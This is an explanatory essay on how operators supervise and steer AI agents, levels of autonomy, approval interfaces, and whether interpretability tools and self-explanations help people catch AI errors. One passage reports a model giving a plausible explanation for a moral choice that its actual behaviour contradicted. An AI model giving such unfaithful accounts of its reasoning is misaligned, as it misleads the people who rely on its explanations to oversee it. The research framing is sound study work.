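# Interfaces for Steering and Inspecting Autonomous AI Systems, and What Interpretability Offers Their Users

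## What does it mean to control an AI system through its behaviour?

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out several actions in a row without a person deciding each one. Driverless cars and warehouse robots that plan their own routes are examples. An AI agent is an autonomous system built on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. It works by reading web pages, writing files, sending messages or running other programs. The operator is the person who directs or supervises the system while it runs, whether a professional in a control room or somebody with a phone. Operators work through an interface, which includes the instructions they type, the settings they choose, the requests for approval they receive, the record of what the system has done, and the stop button.

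Controlling an AI system through its behaviour means changing which actions it takes, within what limits and in what manner, all of which its operator can observe. Suppose an agent keeps sending emails at night. Its operator can tell it not to write to anyone after eight, or turn on a setting, and then check the outbox to see whether it worked. Code enforces the setting, but she doesn't have to read it. Other methods change the system's components instead. A developer could retrain the model, which alters the numbers inside it that produce its behaviour. A programmer could edit the code that connects the model to the mail server, and a technician could remove the network card.

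Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, follow management research in defining control as the capacity to start, limit or end action. They count a model's training as control exercised in advance, along with the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's own. On this account, the operator has only part of the control over the system. They also point out that control needs either limits clearly defined beforehand or a person's judgement in real time, so somebody has to watch the system wherever the limits have gaps.

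### Supervision and its levels

Engineers studied this situation long before language models existed. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called it supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) explains the name by comparing the computer to a supervisor's staff, who turn general directions into detailed actions and summarise the results. The person sets the starting conditions, receives information and makes occasional adjustments, while the computer senses, acts, senses the effect and acts again under a blanket authorisation. An agent that reads a page, clicks a button and reads the next page fits this description well.

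The supervisor works in a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene when necessary, and learn from the experience to plan better. The supervisor makes small adjustments within moments while monitoring, but may take a long time to apply the lessons to the next plan. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors. In a nuclear power plant, by contrast, electronics trigger the emergency systems in extreme cases, and the people in the control room handle lesser failures and the aftermath.

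No supervisor can follow or absorb everything that happens in such a system. Sheridan and Hennessy therefore want a display that provides exactly the information the current decision requires, presents it in the most understandable form, alerts the supervisor when something may need attention, and suggests courses of action or at least their likely results. Four decades later, these requirements are still a decent specification for the screen on which a user approves an agent's actions.

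Machines can act alone to different degrees, and researchers have long used numbered scales to describe them. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea machines; the car industry's levels of driving automation came later. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the machine's work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, so that a designer can automate the search and leave the choice to a person. They also warned that automation changes what people do instead of simply replacing it. The operator of an automated plant, for example, has a different job that still needs to be designed.

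For AI agents the scale now in use comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who name each level after the user's role:

- **Level 1, operator:** the user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request.
- **Level 2, collaborator:** both plan and work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
- **Level 3, consultant:** the agent leads and asks for preferences and expertise.
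- **Level 4, approver:** the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or wants a signature on a consequential action.
- **Level 5, observer:** the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, nothing else.

Their "operator" is narrower than the usual term, which applies to the person in all five roles. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, classifies products on this scale. For each product, it also covers which actions need approval, whether the user can revoke an approval, and how she can monitor and stop the agent.

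Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. The same model can therefore be easy or hard to supervise, depending on what its developers build around it.

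### What the interface has to make possible

To control a system through its behaviour at any level, an operator must be able to tell it what she wants and what she forbids. She must also be able to foresee what it will do, inspect what it has done, decide whether it may take risky actions, and stop it or take over its task.

Two older bodies of work help to explain why these are hard. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes two gaps between a person and a machine, called the gulfs of execution and evaluation. The gulf of execution lies between an intention and the command that would carry it out. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the display shows and what the person wants to know, which is whether the goal has been reached. In the paper's example, someone wants to control how fast the water in a tank rises, but the meter shows only the current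 level, so she has to read it repeatedly and work out the rate in her head. A second meter that shows the rate would save her this work, even though she could already get the same information from the first.

Letting a user instruct an agent in ordinary language through a chat window may narrow the gulf of execution but widen the gulf of evaluation. Hutchins and colleagues were already wary of interfaces built as conversations, because the conversation stands between the user and a world she cannot see. That worry applies with some force to agents. A user who has an agent manage her bookings, for example, reads sentences about them but never handles the bookings themselves.

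The other body of work comes from robotics. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, ask for three properties in any machine that shares a task with people:

- **Observability:** the machine makes the relevant parts of its status, and of what it knows about the task and its surroundings, visible to others.
- **Predictability:** others can rely on its actions when they plan their own.
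- **Directability:** others can influence what it does, by command or by something milder such as a warning.

As support, Johnson and colleagues cite a field study of scientists who worked remotely with a robot in a desert. Because the scientists could not watch the robot carry out their commands, they lacked the context to work out what had gone wrong. Johnson and colleagues ask for only enough of each property to support the task, since too much information can do as much harm as too little.

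The two schemes fit the operator's four tasks loosely, as follows.

| What the operator must do | Gulf to cross | Property the system needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Say what is wanted and forbidden | Execution | Directability |
| Foresee and inspect behaviour | Evaluation | Predictability beforehand, observability during and after |
| Decide on risky actions | Evaluation, then execution | Observability and directability |
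| Stop or take over | Both, often in a hurry | Directability, plus enough observability to know where the task stands |

### An example: booking a trip

A hypothetical user, Ana, gives an agent access to her email and bank card and asks it to book flights and a hotel for her sister's wedding in Lisbon. The trip must cost less than 900 euros, and no flight may leave before seven in the morning. Products on sale come close to this. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* mentions travel arrangements among the tasks that OpenAI advertises for its personal agents. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that these agents can sign in to websites with stored passwords, and that a ChatGPT feature called Wallet completes purchases with the user's approval. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes an agent that notices a price drop on a television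 its user bought, checks the shop's policy and starts a refund request "once you approve".

**Saying what she wants.** Ana's request sets two limits, but she didn't think to say whether the 900 euros include luggage, or whether the agent may write to the other guests from her address to ask where they are staying. Writing to them would be a sensible way to find a hotel, but she would be mortified. Even the spending limit can be set in two ways. If she types it in a chat, it depends on the model interpreting and honouring it. If she sets it as a spending cap on the card, it holds whatever the model does, but an interface with only a text box doesn't let her set one.

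**Foreseeing and inspecting.** The agent displays a plan that looks fine: find the date in the email, compare flights, book one, and find a hotel near the venue. Ana's mailbox holds two messages about the wedding, and the second moves it by a week, but the agent has taken the date from the first. The plan lists a flight on 14 May without giving a source for the date, so Ana will catch the error only if she remembers the right day. The full log includes the email the agent opened, but she would have to find it among eighty page visits.

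**Deciding.** An approval window appears for a 412-euro payment to an airline. It does not mention that the fare is non-refundable, and it is the sixth such window Ana has seen that evening, after others about cookie banners and a hotel's newsletter. She approves the payment. Feng and colleagues worry about this kind of "meaningless rubber stamping". They also worry that an agent may not be able to tell reliably which actions are consequential, which is probably a harder problem. If the agent requests approval before each payment but not before it accepts a hotel's no-cancellation terms, Ana never gets to decide whether to be bound by those terms.

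Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, propose grading decisions by risk. The AI makes routine decisions alone, proposes actions under supervision when the stakes are moderate, and leaves the final decision to a person when they are high. Under this scheme, Ana would always be asked about the non-refundable fare and never about the cookie banners. The scheme assumes that someone can grade the actions correctly in advance, which Feng and colleagues doubt.

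**Stopping or taking over.** Ana notices the wrong date while the agent is filling in the hotel's form, and presses stop. This prevents the next action but does not recover the 412 euros already spent, and she cannot tell whether the hotel has received the form. To finish the job herself, she needs the booking reference, the account the agent opened in her name and the cancellation deadline. Whether she can take over depends on the product. At Feng and colleagues' level 2 she could take control at any moment, but at level 3 she might only be able to pause the agent and send it messages.

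### Why a tiresome control is an unsafe one

Ana's lapses are common, and human-factors researchers have names for them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Complacency means no longer checking a system because it is usually right. An operator is "out of the loop" when the system has acted alone for so long that she no longer knows enough about its state to intervene effectively.

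Adding more controls, such as another confirmation, a longer explanation or a log of every click, backfires past some point because people switch off controls they find tiresome. After six windows, Ana will look for the button marked "always allow", and once she presses it she will no longer be asked about the airline fare or about cookies. Sheridan and Hennessy describe how operators who do not trust an automatic system spend extra time checking it and eventually prefer to do the task by hand, which may well be faster by then. These operators respond to how trustworthy the system seems, whatever its real record. Sheridan and Hennessy also cite an experiment in which near-novices made the opposite mistake, handing a task to a computer although the evidence in front of them showed that they did it better and faster themselves. A clumsy interface can therefore lead a user to give up either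 her protection or the benefit of having an agent.

### Can a system be highly automated and highly controllable?

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) plots automation and human control on separate axes, rather than on a single scale where more of one means less of the other. He argues that designers should often aim for high levels of both. Airbags have high automation and low human control because nobody has time to intervene. Piano playing has low automation and high human control because people want to play the music themselves. A phone camera is high in both because it sets focus and exposure automatically, but also lets the user preview the picture and touch the spot that should be sharp.

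His most detailed example is a pump for pain medication. A plain drip gives a fixed dose, with little automation or control. A more automated pump chooses doses from sensor readings, but sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. A pump with a trigger lets the patient decide when to take a dose, but it needs a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses to prevent an overdose. He favours a design that combines these features. The patient squeezes the trigger, and the machine calculates a suitable dose and blocks a dangerous one. The patient can find out why a dose was blocked, and a control centre in the hospital monitors hundreds of pumps at once.

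Shneiderman sees danger in both too much automation and too much human control. As an example of the first, Boeing left an automatic flight-control system out of the 737 MAX manual and did not train pilots to override it. Too much human control can also be deadly, so he approves of interlocks such as the one that keeps a jet's reverse thrusters off until the plane is on the ground. He concedes that bad interlocks are annoying, such as those that lock car doors too often. He also objects to Johnson and colleagues' description of machines as teammates, and wants people to think of them as equipment they operate. This disagreement matters less for screen design than it may seem, since both sides want the machine's state to be visible and its behaviour to be predictable.

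Shneiderman's dispute with the scales is partly about what "autonomy" means. Feng and colleagues define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user, so high autonomy with high user involvement is a contradiction on their scale. But they also allow for a highly capable agent that consults its user constantly, which would sit close to the corner Shneiderman favours.

Once the terms are clear, the remaining problem is how much attention control demands of the user. The camera works because its user looks at one picture that shows what she cares about, and because a bad shot does her no harm. Booking a trip has neither advantage unless a designer supplies it. The designer could let Ana set a cap on the card once, and then show her a single screen before any money moves, with the total, the dates, the email they came from and the refund terms. The agent would do as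 much of the work as before, and Ana would have more say in it. Whether that counts as high control is still a matter of judgement. Shneiderman placed complex, poorly understood tasks at the research frontier, and listed objective measures of control and autonomy among the things that researchers had yet to develop.

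## What does interpretability mean for someone who is not an expert?

Ana paid for a flight in the wrong week partly because she did not understand her agent well enough to know where to check its work. Researchers discuss this problem under the term "interpretability", which they have never agreed how to define. Lipton (2016) reviewed the machine-learning literature in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* and concluded that the term covers several distinct ideas, three of which matter here.

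In the strictest sense, a model is interpretable if a person can work through every calculation by hand, from the input to the result, in a reasonable time. A bank's one-page table of credit points would meet this standard. People can then object to what they read. Lipton recounts the case of a model that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma, because hospitals had treated such patients more aggressively. A doctor who can see that rule will not use the model to decide who gets less care. How easily a person can follow a model depends on its size as much as its type, and Lipton points out that a long enough list of rules is harder to follow than a small neural network.

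People also call a system interpretable when it comes with an explanation added afterwards, such as a sentence of reasons, a highlighted part of a picture or a similar past case. The model itself can be as complicated as necessary. Lipton remarks that humans are interpretable only in this way, since we explain our decisions without knowing how our brains produced them. A chatbot's answer to "why did you suggest that?" is also an explanation of this type, and researchers call it a self-explanation.

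In the remaining sense, interpretability means an account of a model's internal mechanisms. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe mechanistic interpretability as the attempt to identify how a network's individual components work together to produce its output, and add that the resulting account may itself be complex. Nobody can follow a large language model's computation by hand, so the user of an agent has to rely on added explanations and, perhaps, accounts of its internal mechanisms.

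She does not always need either. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human", and notes that a machine that sorts letters by postcode can do without it. Interpretability is needed when the problem is incompletely specified, because nobody can list every way the system might fail or write down everything its users care about. Ana's request was incomplete in this way because it left out luggage and the other guests.

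### What people want to know when they ask why

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences on how people explain things to each other. Its main finding is that people usually ask why something happened instead of something else they had in mind. In Miller's example, a user asks why a program labelled a picture as a spider instead of a beetle, and the useful answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. Spiders and beetles also have different numbers of eyes, but one good difference is enough. Miller also found that people expect one or two selected causes, not the complete set, and find causes more satisfying than statistics.

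Ana's agent booked a flight for 14 May instead of the 21st. If the agent explained, "I chose the cheapest flight for the wedding date," that would be a fair account of the booking but useless to Ana. Asking "Why the 14th and not the 21st?" would lead her to the two emails, but she can ask this only if she has already thought of the 21st, and by then she is halfway to finding the mistake. To help her, the interface has to point out the contrast itself, for instance by showing that the two emails give different dates.

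The 2024 paper *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* distinguishes contrastive explanations from counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to the input that would have altered the result. Someone refused a loan may care less about the reason than about how much more income she would have needed to be accepted.

All of this concerns a single decision, but before Ana hands over her next trip, she also needs to know whether the agent generally takes the first date it finds. Doshi-Velez and Kim call these two kinds of understanding local and global interpretability, and users easily treat an explanation of one decision as a general rule. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers that dolphins swim,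 "because all aquatic animals swim". A user will infer that the model will also say starfish swim. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled her about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) consider it dangerous to confuse the two, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. An obviously bad explanation at least makes the user wary.

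*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a model's explanation not matching its behavior. The researchers gave GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve into the men, even though the numbers were still equal. Someone who read only the first answer would have learned a respectable principle that the model did not follow.

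Researchers cannot observe a model's reasons directly, so they use indirect tests of whether an explanation is faithful to those reasons. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary between tasks and models. A common test deletes the words that an explanation names as important and checks whether the answer changes. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that a language model can give different answers to the same input on different runs, so one changed answer is weak evidence that the deleted words mattered. Ordinary users are in a worse position, because by reading an explanation they can judge only how plausible it is.

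### A definition that can be tested

For operators, it makes sense to call a system interpretable to a person if that person can predict what it will do, notice its errors and correct it. Miller's definition is similar, the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, but understanding is harder to observe than these three abilities. Because the abilities depend on the person, a system can be interpretable to its developer but opaque to Ana.

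One objection is that somebody can pass the test without understanding any causes. A driver who has learned that her car brakes late for cyclists can predict this, notice it and brake herself without knowing why it happens. Her rule of thumb seems good enough for driving until a software update changes the car's behaviour and the rule fails. A fair test therefore has to include unfamiliar situations, where understanding causes matters most.

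A person can have one of the three abilities without the others. A native speaker can spot mistakes in a translation without being able to predict them, and a user may know that her agent will write to strangers but find no setting that prevents it. The second case is arguably a failure of control more than of interpretability, but the difference will matter little to her. It is therefore better to measure each ability separately than to average them.

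**Predicting outputs.** Participants see an input, sometimes with an explanation, and guess what the system will do. A high score may not show that they understand the system, because someone who knows the subject can score 80% on a system that is right 80% of the time by always giving the correct answer. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when they used language models in place of human participants. On several datasets, the language models predicted a classifier's output more than 70% of the time from the task description and category names alone, even though the classifier was wrong on half of the test items. Explanations changed their predictions only a little. Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases where the system errs.

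One way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps a person predict how a system will respond to a changed input. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen and colleagues, 2023) sets out the logic of this test. A person sees an input, the output and an explanation, and forms a mental model of the system. If the explanation is good, she can correctly predict the system's output for many new inputs. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to real conversations. In 26 of 30 attempts at one of them, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated which numbers a short program could return. The program named two of its quantities "max" and "min", and when these were renamed "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 attempts. Someone who understood the error should have been able to predict that the new names would make it much less frequent.

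Mayne and colleagues turn such predictions into a score for explanations:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it adds 9 of the 30 points available, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, self-explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%. But in about 5% to 15% of cases, all five of the language models used as predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation.

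People seem to get less out of explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4, by then an old model, would answer altered yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% without its explanations to 63.4% with them, a gain of about 5% by Mayne and colleagues' formula. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of the rise in confidence may come from seeing each question a second time, but it is still large for about 14 more correct predictions in 700. Hong and Roth read their results more favourably, as evidence that explanations help. They also found that a language model acting as judge agreed with the human predictions only about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%, so results from AI predictors may not carry over to people.

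**Finding planted errors.** The experimenter plants errors in some outputs and asks participants to find them. The score must include both the share of planted errors they find and the share of sound outputs they wrongly flag, because someone who flags every output would find every error.

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest showing people an output and asking them what would have to change to produce a different, desired one. The equivalent for an agent is to let the user correct it and then check whether the next run comes out right.

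### A hundred decisions

The measure closest to everyday use is which of a system's outputs people accept and which they reject. Overreliance means accepting an output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. Suppose a system makes 100 decisions and gets 80 right, and its user responds as follows.

| | System right | System wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User accepts | 76 | 14 |
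| User rejects | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 80 | 20 |

Her underreliance is 4 out of 80, or 5%. Her overreliance is 14 out of 20, or 70%. Even if she corrects every error she rejects, she ends up with 82 good decisions, two more than the 80 she would have had by approving everything unread.

A trust questionnaire would miss this. She accepted 90 decisions and 76 of them were good, so the system seems to her to work well. She might rate her trust at four out of five, which is reasonable for a system that is right four times in five. A second user, who accepts the same 76 good decisions but only 4 of the bad ones, might also answer four. His overreliance is 20%, and he ends up with 92 good decisions. The two users differ in which decisions they doubt, and a question about the system as a whole does not measure that. Afroogh and colleagues make the same distinction, defining trust as psychological confidence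 and reliance as practical dependence.

Making the first user more suspicious would not necessarily help. If a warning led her to reject half of everything she used to accept, good and bad alike, her overreliance would fall from 70% to 35%, but her underreliance would rise from 5% to 52.5%. Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors therefore have to report both rates, because the drop in overreliance alone would make the warning look like a success.

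The calculation requires knowing which 20 decisions were wrong. An experimenter knows this, but in ordinary use often nobody does, so counting how often customers click "approve" tells a company very little about how well they supervise.

### Who needs to understand what

Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann (2021), in *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?*, drew on 222 papers and sorted the field by the questions users are supposed to ask. These range from where a model fails to how fair its decisions are. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that people differ in expertise and in how long they can spend on an explanation. Together, these differences suggest the four rough groups below.

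| Person | Typical question | Time available | What she must be able to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Where does it fail, and what causes that? | Hours or days | Trace a whole class of errors and change the model or code |
| Professional operator | What will it do next, and does it need me? | Seconds to minutes | Predict it in familiar and odd situations, and step in |
| Casual user | Why did it do this and not what I meant? | Seconds | Spot a costly mistake and correct it in ordinary words |
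| Affected person | Why was I refused, and is that fair? | Days, but for one decision | Check the reason and contest it |

The person affected by a decision fits the definition least well. She never operates the system, and she sees only one decision, so she can't predict the next. She can only seek a correction, which she has to obtain through somebody else. Lipton argues that an explanation helps her only if it makes claims that could be false and gives her a way to have the decision changed if they are. An applicant who learns that the bank counted a missed payment in March can produce her bank statement to dispute it, but she has nothing to dispute if the bank's letter mentions only her "overall profile".

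Developers design most of the explanations for all four groups. Miller describes this with a borrowed phrase, "the inmates running the asylum", because he doubts that developers are good judges of what the other groups need.

### PatchLens: research tools for non-experts

Perhaps casual users could use the same tools as developers. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tries this with a website that lets people without technical training look inside a language model and change what they find. The model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which computes numbers called activations. PatchLens translates the activations at each layer into the words they are closest to and shows these words in a grid. The user can drag a cell from one sentence's grid onto another's. In the standard example, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and the same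 sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome". After the user drags a cell from the first grid into the second, the model completes the Colosseum sentence with "Paris", which shows that the activations at that spot affect the answer.

Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned 61 people with no formal background in AI to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to how language models are built. Everyone then took a 13-question test on how such models produce text. The PatchLens group averaged 7.44 correct answers and the Transformer Explainer group 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 questions worse for PatchLens to 0.34 better, so PatchLens may have taught less or about the same, but it is unlikely to have taught much more. One question depended on the word "weights", which only Transformer Explainer had taught, and excluding that question shrinks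 the gap to 0.91.

The groups differed far more in what they did. Of the 32 people who used PatchLens, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 who used Transformer Explainer. One participant turned a tutorial example about a favourite colour into a test of whether the model remembered her favourite pet. However, the PatchLens tutorial suggested at each stage that learners try a prompt of their own, and its grid stays empty until somebody enters one, while Transformer Explainer opens with an example already running. The result shows that non-experts will experiment once a tool has shown them how to pose a question, but it is unclear whether seeing inside the model made them more likely to do so.

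In the study, the groups' ratings of their own understanding also did not indicate which group had done better on the test. PatchLens users rated their ability to explain the material at 3.45 out of 5 and scored 57% on the test, while the other participants rated theirs at 3.30 and scored 67%. The difference in ratings is small enough to be chance.

By the definition above, the main question is still open, since nobody asked the participants to predict a model's behaviour, catch its errors or correct it. Other evidence gives some reason for doubt. Karvonen and colleagues gave AI agents three research tools that read activations and asked them to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The agents did no better than others that saw only the conversation. The tools often detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them.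 One tool's descriptions stated that link explicitly for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies, where researchers had trained a hidden quirk into the model. An operator's problem is usually closer to the prompt edits, because she wants to know what an ordinary system will do if she words her request differently.

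## Do explanations help people notice when an AI system is wrong?

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. A doctor receives a suggested diagnosis, or someone asks a chatbot whether she may legally collect rainwater, and either can take the answer or leave it. Developers often attach an explanation in the hope that people will then catch the system's mistakes. For that to work, four things have to happen:

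1. When the advice is wrong, something in the explanation gives the error away.
2. The person reads the explanation closely enough to come across it.
3. She recognises it as a flaw.
4. She rejects the wrong advice, and goes on accepting advice that is right.

Suppose a program diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and highlights the part of the picture that influenced it most. If it highlights the patient's shoulder, the doctor should distrust the diagnosis. A plausible but unfaithful explanation wouldn't help the doctor notice the error, because it would highlight the lungs no matter what had influenced the program. But explanations have also failed to help people in experiments where the error was visible.

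### Explanations can make wrong answers more convincing

By 2020, several studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI's advice came with an explanation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) points out that in these studies the AI was far more accurate than the people. In one of them, people identifying fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's advice, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI more often will improve their results, whether or not they understand the explanation.

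Bansal and colleagues therefore recruited 1,626 people for tasks that they and the AI did about equally well. Participants judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI judged 84% of the reviews correctly and answered 65% of the logic questions correctly. Some participants saw only its answer and its confidence, given as a percentage. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the review or a short written argument for the answer. Participants who judged reviews earned a bonus for more than 90% accuracy, so copying the AI would not earn it.

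On the beer reviews, people working alone scored 82%. They reached 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the phrases behind its answer. No kind of explanation did significantly better than the confidence figure alone in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Phrases that a person had picked out worked no better than those a program had picked.

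An example from Bansal and colleagues suggests why explanations can fail to expose an AI's mistakes. A review opens with praise and ends with criticism, and the AI calls it positive and highlights the praise. The highlighted sentence is positive, so the explanation doesn't reveal the error, and a hurried reader may stop there. When the AI's confidence was low, Bansal and colleagues also highlighted the best evidence for the other answer. People then agreed with the AI less often, but their accuracy did not improve. In each set of reviews, the AI was still right about 18 of the 25 where its confidence was lowest, so the extra suspicion was usually misplaced.

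### Clinicians who could see the flaw

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard, 2023) tested explanations that did expose the AI's error. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. They had to diagnose pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. All of them saw AI predictions for some of the patients, and 226 also saw explanations.

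Some predictions came from systematically biased models. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that these models' explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. According to HealthDay (2023), the biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points compared with no AI at all. With explanations, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops was small enough to be due to chance.

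A lack of medical knowledge is unlikely to explain this. The clinicians may have barely looked at the highlights, or may not have known how to read them. Knowing that the AI had a bad reason for its prediction also may not be enough to make the diagnosis. A clinician who sees that the AI used bone density learns that its prediction is worthless, but she still has to work out whether the patient has pneumonia, and the prediction may already have influenced her.

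Other experiments with doctors have also found little benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of the field, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when explanations were added, but the further gain was not statistically significant. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs. The AI's suggestions shifted their prescriptions considerably, but adding an explanation did not increase the effect. The doctors' reports of how useful they found the explanations were also unrelated to whether the explanations had influenced them, so asking users is a poor way to find out whether an explanation works.

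*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) is an apparent exception. It tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so it can show that explanations lead people to accept good advice, but not whether people notice bad advice.

### What the averages hide

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI's advice came with an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison, and Vaccaro and colleagues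 suggested that researchers turn to other questions.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. As before, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). This time, though, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). The comparison is across experiments that also differed in their tasks and participants, so explanations may not have caused the larger gains. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory.

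Even if explanations did lead to better decisions, people might not be noticing more errors. The first user in the earlier example of 100 decisions caught six of the system's 20 errors and ended up with 82 good decisions. Suppose that explanations made her more accepting of everything, so that she accepted three more of the system's correct decisions and two more of its errors. She would end up with 83 good decisions but catch only four errors.

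### When is checking worth the trouble?

Until about 2022, many researchers put overreliance down to mental habits, such as trusting anything that comes with reasons. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, replied that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. They put this in words, but it can also be written as an inequality. A person checks the advice when

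cost of checking < chance that the advice is wrong × loss from accepting wrong advice

Suppose an AI recommends electricity tariffs, one recommendation in five is wrong, and following a wrong one costs the user 5 euros. If she accepts recommendations without checking them, she loses an average of 0.2 × 5 = 1 euro on each. Checking takes five minutes, which is worth 1.50 euros if she values her time at 30 cents a minute, so she doesn't check. If an explanation shows the competing prices side by side and halves the time, checking takes only 75 cents' worth of her time and becomes worthwhile.

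The effect on overreliance depends on how many people are in her position. Suppose 100 users value their time at amounts spread evenly between 0 and 50 cents a minute. Without the explanation, checking is worthwhile for the 40 users who value their time below 20 cents a minute. The explanation raises that threshold to 40 cents, which makes checking worthwhile for 80 users. If everyone who checks spots the error, overreliance falls from 60% to 20%.

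Now suppose the explanation is just as quick to read but exposes only half of the errors, and the users don't know this. Eighty people still read it, but on average only 40 catch the error. Overreliance is back at 60%, and the 40 people who read the explanation but missed the error wrongly believe they have checked.

The inequality also implies that people will check a more reliable system less. If only one recommendation in 50 is wrong, the expected loss falls to 10 cents, and even the quick check is worthwhile for only eight of the 100 users. People will check more when the stakes are higher, but only if they know what is at stake. The chance of error and the size of the loss in this calculation are the user's own estimates.

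Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people with mazes. Each maze had four exits, and a simulated AI suggested one of them, correctly 80% of the time. The explanation was the AI's route highlighted on the maze, which passed through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. The highlighted route reduced overreliance in large mazes, which took much longer to solve by hand, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. The same route written out as "left, up, right" did not help, because following it was hard work. Paying people 50 cents for each correct answer instead of 1 cent also reduced overreliance. In one version, the route turned blue after passing through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit.

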